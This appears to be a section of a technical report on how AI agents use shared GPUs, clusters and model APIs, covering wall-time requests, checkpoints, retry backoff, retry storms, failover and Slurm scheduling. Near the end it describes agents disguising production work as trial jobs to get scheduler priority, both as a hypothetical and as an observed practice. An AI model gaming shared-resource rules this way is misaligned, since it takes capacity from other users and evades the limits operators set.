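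The two tasks that mainly involved training on text kept all four GPUs busy most consistently. Reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained attempts tasks and learns from the results, used them in short bursts with partial or no activity in between. Building the serving software used the GPUs fully for long periods. In a task that spread 16 GPUs over four machines, activity was fragmented and differed from machine to machine. In the last task, the agent wrote a coding harness and barely used its one GPU in a session of up to six hours.

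Zhou and colleagues give no percentages, and one run per task is too few to distinguish the agent's habits from chance. The benchmark also fixed the allocations, so the idle GPU in the harness task does not show that the agent would have asked for one. The plots do suggest that reserving GPUs once for a whole session suits some work badly. An agent could write its code without GPUs and reserve them separately for each phase that needs them, as the database-query agents did with three or four short reservations each. On a busy cluster, though, every new reservation may mean another wait in the queue.

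Agents sometimes stop well before their time is up. Zhou and colleagues repeated the serving task with Claude Opus 5.5 at four lower reasoning settings and told it to use the full 12 hours. It stopped after 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 hours, and the longer it worked, the better its software performed. One GPT-6.1 Sol run misread the elapsed time and stopped after 7.5 hours. If the four GPUs had been reserved for all 12 hours, the shortest session would have left about 33 GPU-hours unused.

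### Choosing a wall-time limit

Even with good data, an agent may face two plausible runtimes. Suppose a job takes three hours with probability 0.8 and five hours with probability 0.2. A three-hour request waits one hour in the queue, and a five-hour request waits four. If the agent requests three hours and the job needs five, the scheduler kills it. The job saves no progress, so the agent resubmits it with the five-hour limit and it starts over.

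With the short request, the job usually finishes after one hour of waiting and three of running. Otherwise the agent spends those four hours for nothing, then waits four more and runs for five:

0.8 × (1 + 3) + 0.2 × (1 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 5.8 hours on average

With the long request, the agent always waits four hours, and the first attempt always succeeds:

4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 hours on average

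With the short request, the job finishes 1.6 hours sooner on average but uses 4.8 more GPU-hours. Each of the eight GPUs runs for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (3 + 5) = 4.0 hours, compared with 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 hours with the longer request.

The choice depends on the probability *p* that the job needs five hours. The short request takes 4(1 − *p*) + 13*p* = 4 + 9*p* hours on average, and the long one takes 4 + 3(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 7 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 3/7, or about 43%, and below that the short request is faster on average. If the long request waited two hours in the queue instead of four, the break-even probability would fall to 1/5.

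A deadline can make the long request the better choice. If the agent submits this job at 10 p.m., the long request finishes by 7 a.m. at the latest, in time for a researcher who needs the results by 9 a.m. The short request usually finishes at 2 a.m., but one time in five it finishes at 11 a.m., two hours late.

Checkpoints remove most of this conflict. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the job's state from which a later run can continue. If the job saves its state just before the three-hour limit, the agent needs to request only the remaining two hours. Assuming this request also waits one hour, the unlucky case takes 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 7 hours instead of 13.

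| Request | Average time to finish | Longest time | Average running time per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours, no checkpoint | 5.8 hours | 13 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Five hours | 7.4 hours | 9 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Three hours, with a checkpoint | 4.6 hours | 7 hours | 3.4 hours |

In this example, the short request with a checkpoint is faster than the long one at any value of *p*. Real checkpoints take some time and storage, and a job that saves every half hour can lose up to half an hour of work when the scheduler kills it, but a job with no checkpoints can lose all its work. In Zhou and colleagues' task of training a language model from scratch, the only failed run, by MiniMax M3 in Codex, had no model to submit because it never saved a checkpoint.

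### Better sources for the number

A pilot run measures the job's speed on the hardware it will use. If the researcher's job consists of 20,000 training steps, and 200 steps take 210 seconds once the program has started, the full training would take about 5.8 hours. A ten-minute pilot on eight GPUs uses 1.3 GPU-hours, which is little compared with the 48 GPU-hours it helps to plan.

The agents in Liu and colleagues' two runs each used less than 300 GPU-seconds on their pilots. In *Singularity-Bench*, Opus 5.5 measured its training speed before deciding how large a model to build, and linked its training schedule to the clock so that training would finish before the deadline. Its model beat the human-built reference, but Opus 5.5 also used a different optimiser, so the result cannot be attributed to planning alone.

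A pilot run measures only the phases it includes. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the final generation of answers, including overhead, used about 8,600 GPU-seconds, compared with 7,200 for the main training. An agent that timed only the training steps would have missed more than half of the total. An agent should time each phase separately and add the time for loading data, evaluating the model and saving results.

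Records of earlier jobs cover the phases that a pilot leaves out. Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and looking up the figure instead of asking the model. The logged times should come from the scheduler or a clock. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, Sol's typical error was 7% with the full session in view. After they removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. The accurate answers came from reading recorded times, which a program can do with less computation.

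Telling a model about its past errors seems to help less. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its forecasts had been. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 on five tasks to 2.3 on five different tasks, but the change of tasks means the feedback may not have caused the improvement. Individual forecasts were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

With enough records, the agent can estimate a quantile, the runtime within which a given share of similar jobs finished. This is more useful than an average. In the wall-time example, the average runtime of 3.4 hours would be a bad limit to request because it is longer than the short runs need, and every long run would still be killed. The relevant quantile in the break-even calculation is 4/7, or about 57%, because the three-hour request is faster if at least that share of comparable jobs finish within three hours. An agent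 with a firm deadline might want 90% or more. With 20 comparable runs sorted from shortest to longest, the 18th gives a rough figure for 90%, though 20 runs are too few to show much about rare delays.

A separate predictor, which is an ordinary program, can combine these sources. The language model gives it facts such as the job's model size, amount of data, and type and number of GPUs, and the program estimates the runtime from records of earlier jobs. Neither *AgentTime* nor Garikaparthi's paper tested such a program on cluster jobs. The closest evidence comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who studied 200 finished runs in each of two harnesses. They found that the number of visible events in a transcript tracked runtime slightly better than the agents' own reports did. The correlations with runtime were 0.91 for the event count and 0.86 for the reports in Claude Code, and 0.52 and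 0.48 in Codex.

A predictor built on old jobs can fail on a new kind of job or after the cluster's hardware changes. In either case, the agent should run a pilot and save checkpoints, and the program should record the actual runtime for the next request.

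## Retrying after a refusal without making the shortage worse

A service can refuse even a well-timed request for the right amount of capacity. Waiting a minute gets the researcher's agent past its token limit, but it wouldn't fix an expired password. If a service refuses a hundred agents at once and they all retry two seconds later, they can keep it overloaded after the original cause of the overload has passed.

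### What the refusal means

A web service normally reports a refusal with an HTTP status code and a short message. The agent needs both because the code doesn't always identify the exact cause. For example, a 429 ("too many requests") may refer to a limit that clears within a minute or to a weekly quota that resets on Monday.

| Refusal | Usual signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lack of capacity | 502, 503 or 529, or a dropped connection | Wait, then try again a few times |
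| Rate limit | 429, often with a time to wait | Wait at least that long and send calls more slowly |
| Exhausted quota | 429 or a billing message | Stop until the quota resets, or ask the principal |
| Invalid request | 400 | Correct the request before sending it again |
| Failed login | 401 or 403 | Stop and tell the principal, without trying other credentials |

Only a temporary shortage or a rate limit justifies an automatic retry. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that relays model calls from several agents and retries them after a dropped connection or an HTTP status of 429, 502, 503 or 529. A rule based on status codes alone would also retry after a 429 that means the quota is exhausted, and those retries would all fail.

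Sometimes a rate-limit message is wrong. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures in gateways, the shared programs that forward calls to model providers. One gateway kept a count of calls in progress but did not subtract calls that ended in certain provider errors. The count rose to the limit, and the gateway then answered every new call with a 429 although no calls were running. The user who reported the fault had to reset the counter by hand. An agent that still gets 429s after several limit periods should report a possible fault instead of waiting longer.

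A job waiting in a cluster's queue has not been refused, and an agent that cancels and resubmits it may only lose the job's place.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the service acted on it. Suppose the researcher's agent submits its training job and the connection drops before the job number arrives. If the cluster accepted the job and the agent submits it again, the job runs twice and uses 96 GPU-hours instead of 48. A duplicate order for the rented server would bring the bill to about $263 at October's transaction price, above the $150 cap.

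An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Checking a job's status is idempotent, while submitting a job usually isn't. The programming site DZone therefore advises against automatic retries of job submissions.

A unique identifier can make many such actions safe to repeat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that records its intended action under an identifier before carrying it out. If the agent crashes, its replacement finds the record and repeats the request with the same identifier, so the service can return the earlier result instead of acting again. If the service doesn't support this, the agent can put the identifier in the job's name and search the queue for it before resubmitting.

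Client software may not send an identifier linking retries to the original call unless the developer adds one. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that OpenAI's Python library numbered its retries but sent no such identifier. When the developer added one, the library resent it with every retry.

Repeating a model call does no harm outside the conversation, but the principal may pay twice. Pandey and Singh note that providers bill for the text a model generated before a call failed.

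### Spacing and limiting retries

Backoff lengthens the wait after each failed attempt, so a struggling service receives fewer calls. On its own, it keeps callers synchronised. Agents that fail together all return after one second, then again after two more, then after four. Jitter spreads them out by randomising the wait. Amazon engineer Brooker (2015), in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, recommended combining the two, and most of Amazon's client libraries now support this. The personal site elasticdog gives the formula for the version known as full jitter:

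wait = a random time between 0 and min(*cap*, *base* × 2ⁿ)

Here *n* is the number of earlier retries, *base* is the longest possible first wait, and *cap* is the longest wait allowed. With a base of one second and a cap of 60 seconds, the upper limits on the wait are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, then 60 seconds for every later retry. The average wait is half the upper limit.

A server can include a Retry-After header in its refusal, which tells the caller how long to wait. HiveMind uses that figure in place of its own calculated delay. But if the server sends the same figure to every caller, they will all retry at the same time, so it is safer to treat the figure as a minimum and add a random extra wait.

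Limiting the attempts per request does little to reduce load when every request fails. If 1,000 calls may each retry three times, a complete outage turns them into 4,000 calls. A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests, so with a 10% budget, those 1,000 calls lead to at most 100 retries. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services, suggests another option, a fixed limit such as 60 retries a minute for each running program. Once the program reaches that limit, it reports further failures without retrying.

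A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service. HiveMind's breaker tracks the error rate over 20 requests. If at least half fail, it refuses new calls for ten seconds without contacting the provider, then lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the breaker pauses calls again. Agents that share a breaker don't each have to discover an outage through their own failed calls, so Pandey and Singh recommend putting a shared breaker in the gateway.

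### How three layers turn one request into 64

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose an agent's call passes through the harness, a gateway and the provider's client library, and each layer makes up to four attempts. Each attempt by the harness can cause four by the gateway, and each of those can cause four by the library, so the provider may receive 64 calls for one request just when it is least able to handle them. Google warns about this and advises developers to consider whether a given layer needs to retry at all.

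A harness builder may not realise that another layer is already retrying. OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default, so a harness that makes four attempts through it can send 12 calls. The practitioner's blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends two or three retries in total across all layers, so if the library uses them, the gateway and the agent loop should make none. The blog also describes a lone agent whose retries use up its own rate limit. Its requests then compete with each other for the rest of the session, and it finishes nothing.

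### A hundred callers and 15 requests a minute

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports a retry storm during a test of what happens when one provider fails and its callers move to another. A hundred simulated conversations switched at once to a free version of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. Every refused caller waited exactly two seconds and tried again, so the requests came in waves that kept the service at its limit. Eventually the test system ran out of network connections and crashed.

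At that interval, each caller makes 30 attempts a minute, so 100 callers send 3,000, which is 200 times the limit. Full jitter with a 60-second cap cuts this to about 200 requests a minute once callers reach the cap, since they then wait 30 seconds on average. That is still well over the limit of 15. Meeting the limit requires an average wait of 400 seconds, and therefore a cap of 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

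| How 100 refused callers try again | Average wait between attempts | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Every two seconds | 2 seconds | 3,000 |
| Full jitter, 60-second cap | 30 seconds | 200 |
| Full jitter, 800-second cap | 400 seconds | 15 |
| Shared queue | One attempt each | 15 |

*Calculated for the period when all 100 callers are still waiting and the service refuses calls immediately.*

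The 13-minute cap is appropriate only while all 100 callers remain. Once most have finished, the last few may still wait several minutes even though the service has room for them. A shared queue avoids this by releasing one call every four seconds, so the hundredth call starts after about six and a half minutes and the service refuses none of them.

A small cap on attempts would make most of the callers fail. With a one-second base delay, a caller that makes five attempts waits at most 15 seconds in total. If the rate limit resets once a minute, about 15 of the 100 callers get through and the rest give up.

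Pandey and Singh replaced the fixed interval with waits of 2ⁿ seconds plus up to one random second, capped at 30 seconds. They call backoff with jitter "necessary and sufficient" to prevent the storm, but their results don't show that it is sufficient. All the runs they report used Anthropic as the second provider, so they did not test the new waits against the limit of 15. Their formula also varies each wait by at most one second, and from the sixth retry onwards every wait would be exactly 30 seconds.

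In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh mention that backoff worked in a simulation of 100 callers against the same limit, but they give no figures. The two papers also differ on the damage from the original storm. *ContinuityBench* reports that the share of conversations that survived the switch fell to zero, while *Failure Atlas* reports that 25% of requests failed permanently.

### When overload outlasts its cause

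Retries can keep a service overloaded after the surge or fault that caused the overload has ended. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers resend them a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so 200 fail. The next second, 300 fail. If the server spends much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway, cutting new traffic to 9,000 a second may not end the overload.

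Engineers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger is gone. Zhang and Wang cite a survey of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, which found that retries sustained more than half of the failures.

Zhang and Wang reproduced one on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, with three small models, each on one H100 GPU: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Calls with prompts of about 12,000 tokens arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, jumped to 270% for 107 seconds and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. A caller still waiting after 120 seconds disconnected and tried again within three seconds, up to three times. They counted the service as recovered once it had answered at least 98% of new calls on time for two minutes in a row and its queue was almost empty.

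The surge leaves a backlog of about 182 seconds of work at full capacity, so calls at the back of the queue time out. Without retries, new calls after the surge use 60% of the server's capacity, and the remaining 40% can clear the backlog in about 455 seconds. But if every call times out and is attempted four times, the load rises from 60% to 240% of capacity and the backlog grows.

The three models recovered only when retries were off. With retries on, they answered none of the calls made in the 12 minutes after the surge.

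### Why cancelling abandoned work was not enough

When a caller disconnects, the server may keep working on an answer that nobody will receive. Zhang and Wang had the server abort each call as soon as its caller left, but with retries on, this alone did not restore service in any run. Across the three models, only 13% to 38% of the calls made after the surge received an answer, and many of those answers were late.

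Detailed records from the Qwen2.5-7B runs suggest that this happened because retries reached the GPU too late to finish. The queue held about two minutes' worth of attempts, and each caller timed out after about the same time, so a retry typically reached the GPU less than half a second before its deadline. The server had barely started processing the prompt when the caller timed out, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. At vLLM's default settings, about 84% of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to calls it later aborted.

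An operator might not notice this waste because vLLM's prompt-token counter includes a prompt only once the first token of the answer appears. In these runs, the counter missed about half the tokens processed, so a program that adds servers based on it would have underestimated the load.

Zhang and Wang then tried a retry budget, which rejected retries beyond 10% of new calls over the past minute. They also tried coalescing, in which a proxy (a program between the callers and the server) connects a retry to the original call if the server is still working on it. The caller then receives the answer to the original call, and the server doesn't start the work again.

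| Control for Qwen2.5-7B, retries on | Service recovered | Later calls answered within 120 seconds | Later calls answered within 14 minutes | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 78–82% | 82–85% | 51–54% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | Yes | 99% | At least 99% | 51–53% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 83–90% | 100% | 100% |
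| Coalescing, cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | 89% | 100% | 100% |

*"Later calls" are those made from two minutes after the surge until the end of the 12 minutes. The rows come from several sets of two to four runs.*

The budget holds the load to about 66% of capacity after the surge, so the server can catch up. But about half of the calls made during the surge never receive an answer, roughly the same share as with no control. With coalescing, all of those calls receive an answer, though nearly half of the answers arrive late.

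Immediate cancellation can prevent coalescing, in which a retry joins work already in progress. When the server aborted every call immediately, retries had no work to join, and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, because callers retried within three. Coalescing also suffered when the proxy checked the budget first, because it refused retries that could have joined work in progress. When the proxy looked for that work first, the share of later calls answered rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, mostly through late answers.

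Queue limits gave mixed results. When vLLM refused calls beyond 100 running or waiting, service recovered, but only 41% of surge calls were answered. A proxy with the same limit restored service when it served the newest calls first once more than 50 were waiting, and 93% to 94% of surge calls were answered. When the proxy served calls in order of arrival, service did not recover, because the callers who had waited longest were about to leave.

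An agent that can't continue its task without an answer benefits more from coalescing, because even a late answer is useful. An interactive service whose users would leave rather than wait may do better with a budget and immediate cancellation.

All the experiments used one version of vLLM on one type of GPU, with artificial prompts and a single policy for timeouts and retries. The size of the surge also mattered, since every model recovered from a surge to 150% of capacity despite retries. New calls arrived on schedule whether or not earlier ones had been answered. An agent normally waits for one answer before making its next call, so a group of agents would send fewer new calls during an overload. Zhang and Wang did not test that case. They note that if callers were willing to wait ten minutes, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes before the same cycle could begin. A longer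 timeout is therefore a precaution that has little downside for an agent working overnight.

### Switching to another provider

Instead of retrying, a harness or gateway can send the failed call to another provider, which is called failover. The new provider has no record of the conversation, so the caller must resend it. Pandey and Singh tested failover in *ContinuityBench* with 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message contained a fact, such as a favourite cuisine, and the last asked for it. Just before the answer, the test system cut off OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and sent the call to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

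Over five rounds, Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation and in none when it received only the last message. Sending the full conversation added 59 milliseconds on average, which was negligible compared with the normal variation in response times.

The zero was unavoidable, because a model can't recall a fact it never received. Pandey and Singh present the last-message version as standard practice, but they also report that the popular gateway LiteLLM resends the identical request, which in the usual chat format contains the full conversation. Pandey and Singh work at Metriqual, which runs its own gateway. The result shows that full histories transfer well between two models, but it is little evidence of how often existing gateways lose them.

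When Pandey and Singh moved from 5 simultaneous conversations to 100, a fault in the test software reduced the share of facts recalled to about 28%. The conversations shared one message store, and some overwrote others before the switch. Every call still returned a success code, so ordinary monitoring would have missed the fault. A gateway that stores several agents' histories needs to keep those histories separate and check the content it forwards.

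Failover can also spread the shortage. As happened in the Gemini storm, the second provider suddenly receives the first one's traffic, possibly under a much lower limit. The agent also loses its prompt cache, so the second provider charges the full input price for the whole conversation.

### One scheduler for many agents

A shared queue requires a program that all the agents' calls pass through. Agyemang and colleagues built one, HiveMind, after running 11 Claude Code agents at once on 15 April 2026 through one Anthropic account and one network proxy. Two agents failed when their connections reset and a third failed after a 502 error. The three failures wasted about 135,000 tokens, roughly 45,000 per agent, and about 15 minutes of work. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they do not report trying it.

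HiveMind runs on the user's machine between the agents and the provider. It uses admission control, which limits how many calls can run at once and holds the rest until a running call ends. For Anthropic, the limit starts at five. HiveMind also reads the remaining allowance from the provider's responses and pauses the agents when little is left. If a call fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind retries it with backoff, so the agent gets a slower answer instead of an error.

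The number of simultaneous calls, *c*, follows a rule known as additive increase, multiplicative decrease, which internet connections use to avoid congestion:

- If responses are fast enough on average, *c* rises by 0.5, up to the maximum.
- If responses are too slow or a call fails, *c* falls by half, down to a minimum.

For Anthropic, "fast enough" means an average of three seconds or less. A single error cuts the limit from 5 to 2.5, and HiveMind then needs five good readings to raise it back to 5, so it reduces the load quickly and adds calls gradually.

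Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind mainly on a simulated provider with simulated agents.

| Test on the simulated provider | Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requests a minute | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 requests a minute | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 requests a minute | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 requests a minute | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of the April incident, 13% random errors | 11 | 73% | 18% |
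| 20 requests a minute, 15% random errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Sudden delays | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit because a simulated agent without HiveMind failed at its first error, whereas real client libraries often retry. In the simulation, 73% of these agents failed, compared with 27% in the real incident. The results also vary between runs. In another test of the simulated incident, none of the 11 agents failed with the complete HiveMind system, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

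That test also switched off HiveMind's parts one at a time. Without retries, seven of the 11 agents died. With admission control alone, nine died. When only admission control was removed, none died. In this setup, retries contributed most to keeping agents alive, and the evidence for admission control is weak.

Agyemang and colleagues argue that retries by separate agents would arrive together and trigger the limit again, while HiveMind can space them out. They base this on the general behaviour of such systems and did not test agents that retry on their own. In their tests with real model servers, ten agents used two local servers that queue calls themselves, and none failed with or without HiveMind. These tests show only that HiveMind adds less than three milliseconds to each call. Agyemang and colleagues did not test HiveMind under load on a commercial provider.

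HiveMind controls only the calls that pass through it on one machine. Agents elsewhere that use the same account can still exhaust the limit.

### Leaving retries to the model or to the harness

When a provider refuses a model call, the model isn't running and can't choose how to respond, so the harness or another program must handle the retry. The model can choose only when the refusal comes from something else, such as the cluster or a cloud company, and reaches the model as the result of a tool call.

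If the model handles retries, each decision requires another model call, which resends the whole conversation and counts against the model provider's rate limit. Recovering from one shortage can therefore use up another scarce resource. Garikaparthi found that models judge elapsed time poorly, and one agent cannot see how often the others are retrying. A harness can instead use a clock, a random number generator and a shared budget.

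The model can interpret a message that no fixed rule covers, and it can change the plan. If a server with eight GPUs isn't available, the model might work out that four would finish the job in time, whereas a harness that only retries would keep requesting eight. The model can also judge whether the work is still worth doing after a long delay.

The harness should handle rate limits and temporary failures itself, within fixed limits on attempts and time. If it reaches either limit, it should tell the model what the refusal was, how many times it tried and how long it waited. HiveMind hides temporary errors from the agent, which is convenient for a delay of 20 seconds but risky for one of 20 minutes, because an agent that must start a job by 3 a.m. needs to be told that time is running out.

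In the researcher's case, the harness waits until the token limit resets, then resends the call without involving the model. If the order for the rented server times out, the harness first checks whether the cloud company created the server. If the company quotes $169, the model can look for a cheaper offer, but it needs the researcher's permission to pay more or bid for faster service.

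## Submitting jobs to a shared cluster

On the laboratory's cluster, the researcher's job competes with other people's. Its start time depends partly on how much capacity and time the agent requests and how many jobs it submits. If the researcher has accounts on several clusters, the agent may also be able to choose between them.

### How a scheduler orders jobs and fills gaps

A batch scheduler gives every waiting job a priority, which usually depends on how long the job has waited, its service class and how much capacity its research group has used recently. If the scheduler started jobs strictly in order of priority, a large job at the front would leave machines idle while it waited for enough of them to become free.

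Backfilling runs waiting jobs on those idle machines. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes the procedure in its *Scheduling Configuration Guide*. Slurm works out when each running job should end, then takes the waiting jobs in priority order and finds the earliest time each can start. A job lower on the list may start at once if it doesn't delay the expected start of any job above it. By default, Slurm repeats this every 30 seconds, considers up to 100 jobs each time and plans one day ahead.

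Suppose one server with eight GPUs becomes free at 11 p.m. and a second at 2 a.m. A higher-priority job needs both for two hours, so it will run from 2 to 4 a.m. The researcher's six-hour job then starts at 4 a.m. and finishes at 10, an hour late. But the first server is idle from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. If the agent splits the training into two three-hour jobs with a checkpoint between them, the first can run in that gap and the second can run from 4 to 7 a.m.

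This plan fails if another job takes the gap or the 4 a.m. slot. Based on the pilot run in the earlier example, training should take 5.8 hours, so saving and reloading the checkpoint must fit into the remaining ten minutes.

Backfilling protects only the larger job's expected start time. If the second server becomes free at midnight instead of 2 a.m., the larger job still has to wait until 2 because the agent's job is using the first server.

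Slurm schedules jobs using the time limits users request, and *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026) notes that users tend to enter the longest time a job might take. Some jobs are therefore not placed in schedule gaps where they would have fit. *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (2026) replaced users' estimates with predictions from a machine-learning model in a simulated cluster, which cut waiting time by 11% and the average time from submission to completion by 4%. The gain on a real cluster could differ.

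### Why the hundredth job waits longer than the first

When an agent splits its work into many small jobs, the later ones may wait much longer. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) examines two weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. The cleaned records cover about 65,000 jobs from October 2025 and 80,000 from March 2026. The paper defines a burst as a set of same-size jobs that one user submits to the same partition (a section of the cluster with its own queue) within five minutes.

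In many long bursts, a job's waiting time rose almost linearly with its position in the burst. 100 such bursts contained 55% of October's jobs, and 165 contained 44% of March's. An agent whose one test job starts immediately therefore can't assume that the next hundred will start immediately too.

Garénaux and Bodin infer that a mechanism other than the fair-share rule slows down bulk submissions on Jean Zay. The fair-share rule lowers the priority of accounts that have recently used a lot of computing time. It is probably not the cause, because one user's waiting times dropped back between bursts of submissions while their recorded use, which has a half-life of 14 days, kept rising. Slurm lets administrators cap how many of a user's jobs start in each backfill cycle, but the study does not identify the setting responsible.

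With the bursts removed, the advantage of small requests was less consistent. In October, jobs on the main CPU partition that started within 45 seconds averaged 35 processor cores, compared with 102 for those that waited longer. The difference did not appear in every partition or in both weeks.

### What agents did on Harvard's cluster

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen et al., 2026) measures how agents use Harvard's FASRC cluster, which they share with people. The cluster has more than 1,740 machines and about 2,000 GPUs. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, its 1,611 active users submitted about 7.1 million jobs and used 724,120 GPU-hours.

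Agents work through their users' accounts, so the scheduler's records don't show whether a person or an agent submitted a job. The researchers therefore monitored the programs running on the login machines, taking a full snapshot every five minutes and smaller samples five times a second. They attributed a program to an agent if a known harness, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Copilot, had started it directly or indirectly. They attributed it to a person if it came from an interactive terminal with no agent involved, and excluded everything else.

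Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of those observed, but they submitted 55.8% of jobs and used 29.1% of processor core-hours and 42.7% of GPU-hours.

| Behaviour on the Harvard cluster | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute, median | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Time to inspect, edit and resubmit, median | 16.3 min | 30.1 min |
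| Resubmissions within ten minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Jobs that finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs that finished within five minutes | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| Jobs sent to the test partition | 1.07% | 0.29% |
| Same memory request after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

Agents often experiment by submitting a job, reading its first output, cancelling it, changing something and submitting again. This adds many jobs that last under a minute, but the shares of jobs finished within five minutes are almost equal. The scheduler does about as much planning for each of these short jobs as for a long one.

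Agents also repeatedly check whether their jobs have finished, sometimes in a continuous loop. Zheng and colleagues expect scheduler traffic to grow faster than the number of jobs, because agents submit more jobs and check each one more often. But even if agents submitted every job on the cluster and behaved as they do now, the average number of queries per job would rise from 1.87 to no more than 3.18. A few heavy users may cause more trouble than expected from the average, since agents in that group sent up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did.

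After a job ran out of memory, agents almost always changed the memory request, while people resubmitted the same request 40% of the time. But the study does not report whether the new requests were the right size. An agent that quadrupled its request after every failure would do equally well on this measure while holding memory that other jobs need.

Agents rarely retain what they learn this way after the session ends. Among agent users whose jobs failed, 57% had the same kind of failure on at least two separate occasions, typically about nine hours apart.

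Agents also put a heavy load on the file system. For every 100 jobs they submitted, agents ran 433 commands that read or edited files, compared with 15 for people. They often read a long file in small pieces because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Per user, agents also searched whole directory trees about eight times as often as people did.

### How far the Harvard figures reach

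The headline shares are based on users who ran agents, who may have submitted some of their jobs by hand. If a scientist asks Claude Code to fix a script and then submits a thousand jobs herself, she counts towards the 19.5% and her jobs count towards the 55.8%.

The agents' share seems to depend heavily on whether submissions or jobs are counted. Zheng and colleagues report that agents are 2.285 times as common on the test partition as on the cluster overall. Combined with the 1.07% and 0.29% in the table, this implies that agents submitted only about 23% of jobs. Job arrays, which let a user submit many tasks with one command, may explain the gap. The paper counts an array as one submission but each of its tasks as a separate job, so people who submit large arrays would account for more of the jobs than of the submissions.

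People who use agents also differ from those who don't, and may have run more and shorter jobs even before they had an agent. The study does not compare the same users before and after they started using agents, and it covers less than four weeks of one summer at one university.

Sampling five times a second misses commands that start and finish between samples. Zheng and colleagues don't expect this to bias the results, but the study may undercount agents' activity because agents mostly read and edit files with very short commands, while people keep an editor open for minutes.

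### Giving trial runs priority

A trial run checks whether a script works before the full job starts. If a two-minute trial waits three hours in the queue, the whole project waits too, which is a good reason to start trials ahead of full jobs. Agents would especially benefit because they can act on the result within minutes.

Any such priority also rewards users who disguise production work as trials. Zheng and colleagues describe how an agent could do this by cutting a long job into five-minute pieces and using checkpoints to carry progress from one to the next. Suppose the researcher's agent does this, and each piece spends one of its five minutes loading and saving. Six hours of training then takes 90 pieces. If each waits one minute in the trial queue, the last finishes at 7 a.m., three hours earlier than the ordinary job would. The agent meets its deadline, but it uses 60 GPU-hours instead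 of 48, and the scheduler has to handle 90 jobs instead of one. At the Harvard average, the scheduler would also answer about 286 status queries instead of three.

The Harvard researchers present this case as hypothetical. They did observe agents running production work on test partitions, but they do not say how often. The higher share of agent jobs on the test partition is weaker evidence of abuse, because agents that experiment more would also have more legitimate tests to run.

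Slurm already has several of the tools needed to limit abuse, including service classes for short jobs and caps on how many jobs run at once. Zheng and colleagues want the scheduler to identify genuine trials, limit their size and length, and withdraw priority from users whose jobs don't behave like trials. They also want limits on the agent's side, but leave open whether the model, the harness or the scheduler should enforce them. Enforcing them in the scheduler would cover every harness.

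A cap on simultaneous jobs would not stop the agent in the example, because its jobs run one at a time, each waiting for the previous one's checkpoint. A mechanism like Jean Zay's might miss it too, since the agent never submits many jobs together. A daily allowance of trial GPU-hours would work better. Four GPU-hours would cover six five-minute trials on eight GPUs, but only a small part of the full training. However, an honest user who needed a seventh trial would have to wait in the ordinary queue.

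Agents can also do experimental work without flooding the queue. Safdar and Saadeldin had an agent design image-recognition models. It was allowed only one job at a time, and its instructions banned training on the login machine. Half of its substantive runs lasted more than about two and a half hours. Running one experiment at a time made each result easier to interpret but slowed the project.

### Treating agents as users in their own right

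Zheng and colleagues propose that clusters treat agents as a distinct kind of user, with interfaces and rules designed for them, and that agents take account of site rules and the burden their actions place on others. They reject the present practice of treating agents like any other user. They also reject a ban, which would give up the benefits of agents and would be hard to enforce because agents use the same commands as people.

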